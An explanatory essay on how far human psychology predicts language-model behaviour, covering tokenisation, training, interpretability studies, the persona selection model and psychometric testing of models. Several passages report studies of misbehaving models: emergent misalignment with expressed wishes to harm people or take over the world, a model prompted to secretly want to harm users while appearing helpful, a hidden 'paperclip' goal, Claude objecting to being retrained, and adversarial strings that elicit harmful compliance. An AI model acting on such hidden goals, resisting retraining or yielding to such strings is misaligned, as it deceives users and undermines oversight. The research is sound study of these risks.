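# Human psychology as a comparison for language models: belief, reasoning, memory and introspection

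## How language models work, and what can be compared with a human

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have language models at their core, which their developers trained further to act as assistants. People who use or study these systems often ask what a person would believe, remember or do in the model's place, and expect something similar from the model. This analogy sometimes works and sometimes fails badly. Psychologists have learned a good deal about how people hold beliefs, change their minds, remember things and account for their own choices. Comparing any of these findings with a language model requires some knowledge of what happens when a user types a question into a chatbot.

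### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a user types "What is 36+59?" and wants the answer in one word. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer", where "Leiden" is split into "Lei" and "den" and the other words stay whole.

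Each token then becomes a list of numbers, and the network passes these lists through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions. For each token, the network scores how well the earlier tokens match it, turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. So "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "money". Other layers then process each position separately.

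A language model uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights determine how the network does its scoring and mixing. A large model has billions of them. Training sets them, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The activations are temporary values that the network computes from the weights and the text it is processing.

At the top of the stack the network produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw that favours the probable ones, which is why the same question can get different answers on different days. The new token joins the end of the text, and the whole process runs again for the next one, until the network produces a token that marks the end of the reply. Written out, the probability of a text of k tokens is a product of such single steps:

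P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Each w is a token, and the bar means "given". The context window is the text, measured in tokens, that the model can use to produce the next token.

When the exchange ends, the model's weights are unchanged, and its activations are kept only as long as the conversation needs them. (During the conversation, the attention layers use activations from earlier positions, which the software either stores temporarily or recomputes from the same text.) If the user comes back the next day, the model can take account of the exchange only if something saved the text and puts it back into the context window, as many products do. Van Duijn and colleagues call the code around a model that handles such tasks a "harness", and they compare its stored notes to a notebook that a person consults. The network alone and the network with its stored notes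 can differ a lot in what they are able to do, so anyone comparing a model with a human has to choose first which of the two to compare.

### Training, reasoning text and steering

Training comes in stages. In pre-training, the network predicts the next token across a very large body of mostly human text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens a little more probable. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning changes the weights again by training the network further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Post-training is everything developers do after pre-training to get an assistant. It includes fine-tuning on good answers and usually reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of the kinds of answer that score highly. Post-training teaches the network to write the lines of one character,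 the Assistant.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the difference this makes. The researchers, from Claude's developer Anthropic, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continued with "pickleball". When they asked the question in chat form, it replied that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure by that name. A person who answered "pickleball" about a stranger would be bluffing, but in the first case the model was continuing a sentence that would end with a sport in almost any text it could have come from.

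A model's behaviour can also change without training. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, it will often continue the pattern, with its weights unchanged.

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the answer can depend on the reasoning before it. The extra tokens also let the network do more computation on the question. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which models chose between gambles. The models almost always picked the option with the highest expected value when they used a chain of thought, but without one their choices were noisy and sometimes did not depend on the probabilities at all. A comparison with how humans gamble therefore has to specify whether the model used a chain of thought.

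Some of a model's intermediate steps never appear in its text. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin" without first writing "Texas". They found activations that represented Texas, between those for Dallas and those for Austin. To test whether the model used this step, they replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, and the answer became "Sacramento". This is a form of steering, which at its simplest means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the network runs and seeing how the output changes. Research on people has no real equivalent, so some questions are easier to settle for models than for humans. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method of tracing steps gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they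 published are the successes.

### Three levels of likeness

A human and a model can be alike in their behaviour, in the functional role of their internal states, or in their underlying mechanisms. A pocket calculator illustrates the difference.

The first thing to compare is behaviour. A shopper and a calculator both answer 36+59 with 95. If we compared only their answers to sums the shopper can do, the two would look the same except for her occasional mistakes.

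The functional role of a state consists of what causes it and what it causes. After the sum, the shopper has 95 in mind and the calculator has 95 in its memory. In both, an addition put the number there and the next operation can use it, so in this respect the two states have the same role. But suppose the figures are prices and she has 90 in her purse. The 95 in her mind will now make her put something back on the shelf, and she will mention it if her husband asks why, while the calculator's 95 has neither effect. Whether two states share a role therefore depends on how many causes and effects we count. For a trait like belief we have to count quite a lot, because a belief, as the term is used here, is a state that a system relies on as true across a range of questions and actions.

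Mechanism covers the steps and parts that produce the result. The calculator represents numbers as rows of on/off switches and adds them column by column, carrying a 1 to the left where needed. This is the exact analogue of column addition with ordinary digits, according to the online mathematics magazine Plus. If the shopper adds the way most schools teach, she recalls that 6 and 9 make 15, keeps the 5 and carries the 1. The procedure is much the same, but the calculator uses binary digits and transistors where the shopper uses decimal digits and neurons.

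In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr drew a related set of distinctions that much of the research on language models uses. As Ku and colleagues summarize them, the computational level is the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, the algorithmic level is the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry them out. Marr illustrated the levels with a cash register. In the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, the computational level of this example is the theory of addition, the algorithmic level is the procedure of adding the lowest digits first and carrying, and the implementation level is the wires and transistors. "Mechanism", as used here, covers the algorithmic and implementation levels.

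Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two routes running in parallel. One estimates the total at roughly 92. The other works out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The shopper does add this way, but Lindsey and colleagues found no such procedure in the model. They suggest that it learned to explain addition from the explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

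*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents a number by its positions on several circles. Each position corresponds to the remainder after dividing by a particular number, so 17 is at 1 on the circle for 2, at 2 on the circle for 5, at 7 on the circle for 10 and at 17 on the circle for 100. The model adds on each circle separately and combines the results. It uses the same method for calendar questions. Asked for the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts that to February. When the researchers changed the values on the circles, the month in the answer changed accordingly. However, they had to push the values to many times their natural size, and they call their account incomplete for that reason.

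On this task, the calculator is closer to the shopper in mechanism than the language models are, even though the models learned from human writing and can explain carrying the one in good English. Similarity at one level is a poor guide to similarity at the next. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), which compares how people and models make choices, likewise argues that similar behaviour does not imply a shared mechanism, and that showing one probably requires evidence from inside the network. Its further claim, that different behaviour does imply different mechanisms, seems too strong. A model may fail a test because of the wording or the required answer format, as a child may fail one because she misunderstood the question. In such cases, the difference in behaviour comes from the test conditions.

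We can't simply look inside a language model for the parts of a human mind because, as *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) notes, its layers and activation patterns do not map cleanly onto constructs such as working memory. The linguist Philip Resnik makes the sceptical case well with a thought experiment, which *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) discusses. Aliens arrive on Earth, learn to produce language by reading everything anyone has ever written, and let us probe their brains. Resnik asks why we would expect to find the same machinery there as in our own brains. The paper accepts that this is a fair picture of the situation but expects some convergence on similar mechanisms. The two addition studies support Resnik's view for arithmetic, but each other trait has to be examined separately.

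Similarity at any of these levels does not by itself settle whether a system has experience, that is, whether being that system feels like anything. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that no amount of successful behaviour is enough to establish a mind. Functionalists hold that the right functional organisation would be enough for experience, but their opponents disagree, so a shared functional role settles the question only for someone who already accepts functionalism. The calculator and the shopper carry the 1 by a similar mechanism, but hardly anyone concludes that the calculator feels something.

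### Three uses of the comparison

People use the comparison with humans in three ways, most commonly to predict how models will behave. Psychologists have long known that people are more likely to call an argument logically valid when they agree with its conclusion. Ku and colleagues report that language models do this too, as the human results would suggest. Ku and colleagues also describe tasks on which people do worse when they reason in words, such as recognising a face among faces that would all get a similar description. Models also do worse on these tasks when they use a chain of thought, which someone relying on the general rule that more reasoning helps would not have predicted.

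The second use is in designing tests. Psychologists who study prejudice cannot rely on asking people about it, since people like to look fair, so they measure which words people associate most readily. Ku and colleagues describe a version for language models, in which experimenters gave models words such as "home", "salary" and "wedding" and had them choose between the names Julia and Ben for each. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, often paired Julia with home and wedding and Ben with salary and management. When asked directly whether women are poor managers, it gave a cautious reply that advised against stereotyping. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) borrowed passages from clinical psychology that convey an emotion without naming it. The researchers used them to test separately whether a model detects that a text is emotional and whether it identifies which emotion it is. Because tests like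 these borrow only their design from psychology, they can be useful even if the model turns out to be nothing like a person.

The third use of the comparison, explaining failures, is more demanding because an explanation has to be right about the cause. Human psychology sometimes suggests a good candidate. Models that process images as well as text sometimes report a red circle when the picture shows a red square and a blue circle. People also make this mistake when they have to take in several objects at once, and the usual explanation is that features shared between objects interfere when the mind processes the objects together. Ku and colleagues report that the models' error rates rise with the amount of possible interference, as the same explanation would predict.

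But a comparison with humans is no help with some failures. When researchers gave GPT-4 lists of letters to count, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29. No person who can count to 30 has that problem. Ku and colleagues attribute it to pre-training, because 30 appears in text more often than 29 and a network that learned to predict text does better when the correct answer is probable. According to van Duijn and colleagues, newer models that write out their reasoning do much better on such tasks, but their accuracy still depends on how probable the answer is.

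## Why a model trained on human text might resemble a human

Brains and language models have different parts and learn in different ways, so any similarity in their behavior needs explaining. The usual explanation is that people wrote most of the text the models are trained on. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, set this explanation out in detail in *The Persona Selection Model* and acknowledge that others had the ideas first. They argue that a network can predict human text well only if it models the people who write it and the people who appear in it. On their account, post-training selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it, so human psychology should help us predict what the Assistant will do.

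A reader could accept the first step and still reject the last, so each needs its own evidence.

### Modelling the people in the text

In one example from Marks and colleagues, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a short story. Linda wants David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job, and doesn't know that he wants the same job. In the model's completion, David gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that writing this requires modeling what Linda and David each believe and want. They use the word "persona" for a character that a network learns to imitate, which can be a real person, a fictional one, or a robot from a film.

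One story is weak evidence, because rivals behave badly in many stories and a network could learn that pattern without tracking anyone's wishes. The evidence from inside base models is more convincing. *Whether, Not Which* reports that simple classifiers trained on activations detect emotion in a text as well in base models as in post-trained ones. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in the activations that correspond to character traits form early in pre-training. So the network already carries information about people's feelings and character before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

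A network that predicts a person's next words doesn't necessarily use the same process as a human mind. A sober novelist, for example, can work out what a drunk character will say.

Human writing also contains many wrong theories about how minds work. A character that a model learns from this writing may behave the way people think they behave, and psychologists have found that on some questions people are quite mistaken about their own behavior.

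### Selecting the Assistant

After pre-training, a network that reads a conversation between a user and an AI assistant has many candidates for who the assistant might be. It could be helpful, rude or manipulative. The persona selection model treats these candidates as a probability distribution and each training example as evidence about which one is right. If post-training teaches the network to give reply y to input x, the characters who would probably have given that reply gain probability and the others lose it:

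P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c)

Here c is a character and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Marks and colleagues use this to explain emergent misalignment, a surprising result in which a model trained to write insecure code in reply to simple coding requests began to express desires to harm people or take over the world. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the network initially assigns a probability of 90% to a careful assistant, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one, and that these assistants would write insecure code in 1%, 20% and 90% of tasks respectively. After one training example of insecure code, the probabilities become 25%, 50% and 25%. After a second, the probability of the malicious assistant rises to 69%.

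Other experiments fit the same pattern. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38. Another model was trained on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German.

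The theory can also explain why inoculation prompting works as a remedy for emergent misalignment. Researchers keep the insecure code in the training data but change the user's message so that it asks for insecure code. The model then doesn't become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, whereas praise for real bullying would teach bullying. Inoculation prompting can also be explained without characters, since the network may have learned only a narrow rule to write insecure code on request, but that explanation doesn't account for the bird result.

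A more serious objection is that Marks and colleagues were explaining results they already knew, and the theory might have explained the opposite results just as well. A lot of insecure code comes from programmers who mean no harm. If the careless assistant in the example left a hole nine times in ten, as the malicious one does, the probability of the malicious one could never exceed 10%, however many examples the network saw. We would then expect the model to become careless more than malicious. Marks and colleagues give no figures that would have let a reader predict which would happen. The bird names are better evidence, because few people today use them, so the theory would have had trouble explaining a model that still answered as if it were in the 21st century.

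*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested the prediction that a base model should be able to tell different versions of the Assistant apart if they come from pre-training. Amram told a small post-trained model that it loved owls, or that it loved trains, and had it continue sequences of numbers. The numbers look arbitrary, but earlier research had found that a second model trained on such numbers also comes to love owls. Amram then put a description of an owl-loving or a train-loving assistant before each sequence and measured which description led the base model to assign the numbers a higher probability.

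On this kind of test, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The base model scored 0.62 on single sequences and 0.96 on batches of thirty. The post-trained model that had written the numbers scored only 0.61 on the same batches when Amram asked it directly which assistant was responsible.

In a second experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to secretly want to harm the user but act helpful and harmless. Amram filtered out any answer that revealed this desire. Given batches of thirty answers, the base model scored 0.94 at distinguishing this assistant from an ordinary one, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 when asked directly.

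This is good evidence that the base model already links traits to subtle habits of writing. But some of those habits may be fairly ordinary. When Amram also told the models not to mention their animal, the base model could no longer distinguish owl lovers from eagle lovers by their prose, although it still could by their numbers. It also couldn't use numbers to distinguish an assistant that secretly wanted to harm the user from one that secretly wanted to become the user's closest friend. The experiments come from one researcher working with small models, and they don't rule out that post-training also adds something new.

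Studies of activations bear on that last point. Researchers can break activations down into thousands of separate patterns, called features, and see which texts activate each one. Marks and colleagues describe a "panic" feature that was active in Claude 3.5 Haiku both when the model faced a threat of shutdown and when it read stories about people panicking. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, a feature that responded to quotes from morally questionable characters controlled emergent misalignment. Turning it up made the model's behaviour worse, and turning it down made it better. Another group found a direction in the activations with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful human professionals, and found the same direction in the base models. *Tracing Persona Vectors* adds that trait directions taken from pre-training still steer the model after post-training, which mostly changes how strongly the traits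 show.

Post-training reuses much of what a model learned in pre-training, but "selection" makes the process sound easier than it is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a model whose training text included the Assistant's intended values from the first token. At the end of pre-training, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap that could well be chance. Most of the difference appeared only after post-training. Marks and colleagues also report that post-trained models have some features that base models lack, under 1% of the total in one study. These features often concern refusing requests or answering questions about the model's emotions. They warn that reused features may be easier to interpret, which would lead researchers to overestimate their share.

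### Predicting the character

Marks and colleagues think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to a network, but they see no problem in attributing them to the Assistant, just as readers do with David and Linda. They suggest predicting an AI assistant's behavior by asking what the Assistant would do. For example, Claude prefers not to answer harmful questions, so we can guess that it would also object to being retrained to answer them.

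Assistants sometimes talk as though they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used phrases like "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The model probably drew this claim from its training text, which often describes people wearing such clothes, since a developer would have little apparent reason to train a model to say it.

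But the network can also draw on fictional AIs. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, which is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. The opening words already implied a secret goal, so the result is evidence only of which goal the network associates with an AI that has one. A reader could have predicted that answer from stories about AI, but not from human psychology. Similarly, features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are often active in ordinary conversations with an assistant.

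The training data has few characters who share some parts of the Assistant's situation. Marks and colleagues mention cooperating with many copies of oneself and being comfortable without lasting memory, and they suggest that developers add characters who handle these situations well. Human psychology is a weak basis for predictions here because few people have been in either situation.

### The limited author

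Language models make some mistakes that look unlike any a human character would make. Marks and colleagues describe models that claimed 9.11 is larger than 9.9, miscounted the R's in "strawberry", or gave bizarre answers to familiar riddles with a changed detail. They also describe one that contradicted itself over whether 3 + 5 = 8.

Marks and colleagues reply by comparing the network to the author of a story. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not have known better. Either way, the author is still writing a character. The line would count against the theory only if it had some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. Marks and colleagues think that a model miscounts the R's in a word because the network itself lacks the correct count.

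Marks and colleagues extend the reply to strings of apparent nonsense that get models to comply with harmful requests. Researchers find these strings by automated search, adjusting them until the model is likely to begin its response with something like "Sure". Marks and colleagues doubt that the network treats the string as evidence of an obliging Assistant, and they compare its effect to getting the author drunk. The theory doesn't explain why the string produces "Sure", but it does explain what happens next, because a character who has said "Sure" will usually go on to help.

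As it stands, this reply comes close to making the theory impossible to refute. If we attribute human-like behaviour to the character and everything else to the author's limits, hardly any result could count against the theory. The theory needs evidence for a limit that is independent of the mistake it is meant to explain. There is some evidence of this kind for mistakes with letters. A network receives tokens, which usually contain several letters each, so we would expect it to have trouble with spelling whichever character it is writing.

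That also suggests a test, because an author's ignorance should affect every character the author writes. If a network miscounts the R's in "strawberry" as the Assistant but counts them correctly when it continues a school worksheet, then ignorance didn't cause the mistake, and the theory needs another explanation for it. The 9.11 mistake is harder for the theory to explain than the strawberry one because, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, the models are generally good at mathematics.

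### How much the character accounts for

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything an AI assistant does, and they describe a range of views on what else there might be. On the most alarming view, the network is a "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, with alien goals of its own, and the Assistant is a mask it can take off. At the opposite extreme, the network is more like an operating system. It has no goals, and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters it runs. A second character could also be playing the Assistant, as an actor would, or the Assistant could be an innocent participant in a story that ends badly.

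An intermediate possibility between the extremes is that a simple mechanism switches between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can write Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to write an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The user gets the same misleading answer either way, but a psychologist who examined Bob for signs of lying would find none.

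One of their experiments tests whether the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes as the user. In the test message, a user offers two tasks and says a coin flip will decide between them. Heads means a harmless problem about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same bias appeared across many versions of the message, while the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

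The network was writing the user's words here, before the Assistant had said anything. A pure predictor of text would have no reason to favour heads, so post-training must have changed more than the Assistant's lines. All the views are consistent with this. The network may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or the network may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues don't think the result is strong evidence for any one view over the others. They also found that when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, it continued the request as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model might. This suggests that post-training doesn't affect everything the network writes.

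The resemblance could weaken as post-training grows. Networks have learned to play Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, with no human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from a human-like character. Marks and colleagues' impression was that the theory had not become less useful during 2025, when developers scaled up post-training a lot.

### Ghosts, animals and human words

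Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls language models ghosts rather than animals because they were shaped by imitating human text, not by evolution. Evolution gave animals hunger, fear and attachment, which help them keep their bodies alive. The best argument for Karpathy's picture is that a network can learn from human writing to reproduce what people say and do when they are afraid, without having anything to protect. If this is right, models should resemble humans closely in behaviour that is well documented in writing, but poorly in behaviour that depends on having a body or a single continuous life.

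Marks and colleagues could agree with most of this, since they also think the likeness comes from imitation. They disagree mainly about how far to trust it. A frightened person's behaviours are consistent with each other because the same fear causes them all. A ghost's behaviours may have no such common cause, so we would have to check each one separately.

A 2026 blog post, *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist*, is much more confident. Its author spent two months in long, informal conversations with Claude and Qwen, a Chinese model family, and came away convinced of a "surprisingly deep analogy" with humans. The author had expected to find alien emotions, or models baffled by human ethics, and found neither. Methods that work on people also seemed to work on the models, which did better work after a little appreciation or when told why a task mattered, and opened up when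 the author showed interest in them. The author suspects the likeness extends to the processes underneath the character.

A commenter on the post objects that language models are easy to lead, and compares the method to attempts to teach gorillas sign language, where, the commenter says, much of the apparent success came from leading by the teachers. The objection is strong because a network continues the text it receives, and in human writing a warm, confiding question tends to get a similar answer. In one case the author asked Claude what would make it feel safe, answered its questions, and then saw a change that looked like a person relaxing. The same exchange in a novel would probably end the same way. So we can't tell from conversations like these whether the model resembles a human in any way beyond the character it produces. The claim that appreciation improves a model's work is easier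 to check, because someone else can grade the work, but the post supports it only with personal experience.

Another commenter says that almost all of the likeness comes from training on human data, and that models don't have to resemble humans. This is consistent with the likeness, but it means we shouldn't expect it from every AI system.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, focus more on what the analogy stops researchers from trying than on whether it is true. They first measured how often abstracts describe models in human terms. A language model judged whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of a word like "system" or "model", and an abstract counted if "he" or "she" fit better in at least one sentence. Among computer science abstracts that mention language models, the share rose from just over 40% in January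 2023 to 48% in December 2024. Because a single sentence was enough for an abstract to count, the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves.

Ibrahim and Cheng give examples of alternatives that developers can miss when they rely on human analogies. Developers cut text into words and parts of words, which seems natural to people, but models that read raw bytes instead have shown promise in handling spelling mistakes. Developers have models reason in sentences because people explain their reasoning that way, but a model can also feed its internal state back into the network without first turning it into words. Ibrahim and Cheng don't want to ban human analogies, and grant that attention layers and chains of thought both drew on them.

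Most of this is compatible with the persona selection model, because Ibrahim and Cheng discuss how to build a better network, while Marks and colleagues discuss how to predict the character it produces. The two do conflict over words that are used for both the network and the character. "Hallucination", for instance, suggests a mind that has briefly lost touch with reality. But the model that gave "pickleball" as a stranger's sport had not malfunctioned, so someone looking for a temporary fault would look in the wrong place. On the other hand, "the Assistant is trying to please the user" is a short description that helps people predict what the model will do, and a description of the same behaviour in terms of weights and tokens would be long and wouldn't help much.

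### The network, the character or the conversation

Anyone who compares a model with a person also has to decide what corresponds to the person, which could be the network, the character, or a single conversation. This question hardly comes up with people, because each person has one brain and one personality and usually takes part in one conversation at a time. A popular model has many conversations at once, all with the same weights.

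Suppose Ana and Ben each open a new chat and type the same question: "Should I tell my friend that I don't like her fiancé? Start with yes or no." The network processes the same tokens in both chats and computes the same probabilities, 60% for "Yes" and 40% for "No". The software then draws at random from those probabilities, and Ana gets "Yes" while Ben gets "No". Ana goes on to read that good friends are honest, and Ben reads that the decision is his friend's to make. Each reply is sensible and consistent, but the two contradict each other.

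If a person did this, we would think she was confused or two-faced. Has the model contradicted itself?

The network hasn't, because it did exactly the same thing both times. (The 60% is the probability that the next word is "Yes", not the network's confidence that Ana should speak up.) Each conversation is also consistent. If we compare each conversation to a person, Ana and Ben have talked to two people with the same upbringing who happen to disagree and can't hear each other.

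The character is the difficult case. According to the persona selection model, post-training leaves the network with a range of possible Assistants, and both chance and the text so far affect which one appears. Perhaps Ana got a blunter Assistant than Ben, or perhaps they got the same Assistant, who could have given either answer about a fiancé. Asking for an opinion on a bad poem in Ana's chat, to see whether the Assistant is blunt about that too, wouldn't settle the question. The "Yes" is now part of the text and counts as evidence that the speaker is blunt, so the Assistant may have become blunt by giving that answer.

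Context can change the character much more than one random word can. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured the preferences of Google's Gemma-3-27B among the same 500 tasks as the default Assistant and as each of fifteen other characters. The aim was to find characters whose preferences differed measurably from the Assistant's, and enough of them did for the paper's experiments. Because those characters were selected for being different, the result doesn't show how much a typical instruction changes preferences. It does show that a preference measured in the Assistant need not belong to the network as a whole, although the coin-flip experiment shows that the Assistant and the network are not completely separate.

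Conversations can also split. If Ana dislikes the answer she gets, she can have the software generate another, and this time it may be "No". Another commenter on the naturalist post remarks that people would approach conversations differently if someone could roll them back like this. If Ana keeps both versions open and continues each in turn, neither has a better claim to be the original conversation, because both contain everything that came before the split. The common comparison with a person who has amnesia doesn't fit this case well, since it assumes one person who carries on and forgets.

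Which counterpart to choose depends on the question. To find out what information is available to a model, we should look at the network and test it with more than one character. To find out the Assistant's usual opinions, we should look at many separate conversations, because any single answer may be due to chance. Asking whether the model has changed its mind makes sense only within a conversation. If Ana asks again in a new chat tomorrow and gets a "No", the model has not reconsidered its earlier answer.

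## How to test a comparison, one trait at a time

Choosing the network, the character or the conversation as the counterpart of a person does not tell us whether a particular trait carries over. The following six steps for finding out combine advice from several sources on psychological measurement and on comparisons between humans and machines:

1. Define the trait without assuming a human body or brain.
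2. Work out what the comparison predicts that a rival explanation does not.
3. Match the conditions under which people and the model take the test.
4. Vary the wording and the materials.
5. Intervene on the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes.
6. Claim likeness only at the level the evidence reaches: behaviour, functional role or mechanism.

Lin (2026) explains in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that how much evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. A psychologist who uses a model to sort diary entries into anxious and calm ones only has to check its labels against those of human readers. If she says that the model itself is anxious, she has to show that her test measures anxiety in a model. If she wants the model to stand in for human diarists, its answers have to match those of a real group of people. If she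 says that the model shows how human anxiety works, she needs evidence from inside the network.

### Failing a test and lacking an ability

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should respect this distinction. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction without the word "knowledge" to avoid the objection that it applies only to people. They define performance as how closely behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by copying her neighbour's answers, or have the competence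 and still fail because she panics in the exam.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to models in one direction only. When a model succeeds, researchers look for a trick, but when it fails, they conclude that it lacks the ability. Anthropocentric bias means denying a system an ability because it fails in an unfamiliar way or succeeds by non-human means. It is the opposite of the more familiar error, anthropomorphism, which means ascribing human traits to a system without sufficient evidence. Some linguists have used Chomsky's distinction to dismiss language models altogether, as mere records of how people use language. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, thinks this may be premature, because researchers can control what a model learns from and then alter its internal workings.

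Unequal test conditions can make a model look worse than it is. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received only the sentences. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

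The test method matters too. A researcher can ask a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or check which one the model assigns a higher probability. Models often do better on the second measure, since it doesn't require them to judge grammar.

A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars. After a few rounds of internal processing it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". In other networks, memorised answers interfere with a general method the network has already learned.

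But a defender of language models could use factors like these to excuse any failure. GPT models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had run the original tests, replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which language models do badly. The drop in scores fits both explanations. To decide between them, we could number the letters in the prompt, so that the models don't have to count, and see whether the scores recover.

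Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the view that an unfamiliar method can't be real competence. This view would mislead us about Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-route method of addition. Competence depends on whether a method works on new sums, so a strange but general method would qualify and a table of memorised sums would not.

The human standard can be inflated. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for the habit of defining a mental ability in human terms while exaggerating how good humans are at it. For example, people would fail a standard of understanding that required readers to be unaffected by how predictable a text is, since they overlook typos in predictable sentences. Yet van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable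 one, a gap they consider much too large for a system with a robust grasp of the task. We can avoid anthropofabulation by giving people the same test and comparing the size of the effect.

### What a questionnaire measures

Psychologists can't observe traits like anxiety or extraversion directly, so they infer these traits, which they call constructs, from answers and behaviour. Construct validity is the accumulated evidence that a score means what the researcher takes it to mean. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, stresses that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the questionnaire. Lin cites one strict account in which a test measures a trait only if the test-taker has the trait and changes in it cause changes in the score.

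A questionnaire can meet this condition for people but not for a model. A person who agrees with the statement "I worry about the future" usually does so partly because she is anxious. Lin points out that human anxiety requires an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that can come to harm, and that nobody has established these for language models. A model can agree with the statement because people often do, or because post-training has made it inclined to agree. Some models have agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". When researchers checked which answers to personality questionnaires went together, the models' answers grouped mainly by whether an item was worded for or against a trait, and much less by which trait it measured.

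The model may also have seen the test before. Lin notes that the items of the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, appear word for word in text from the web, so a model may be reproducing familiar answers. Writing new items helps, but a new item in an old format can still trigger an answer the model learned from old items. For example, on one set of puzzles about a character's false belief, GPT-4 solved 97.5% when an object was in a box and none when the object was on the box.

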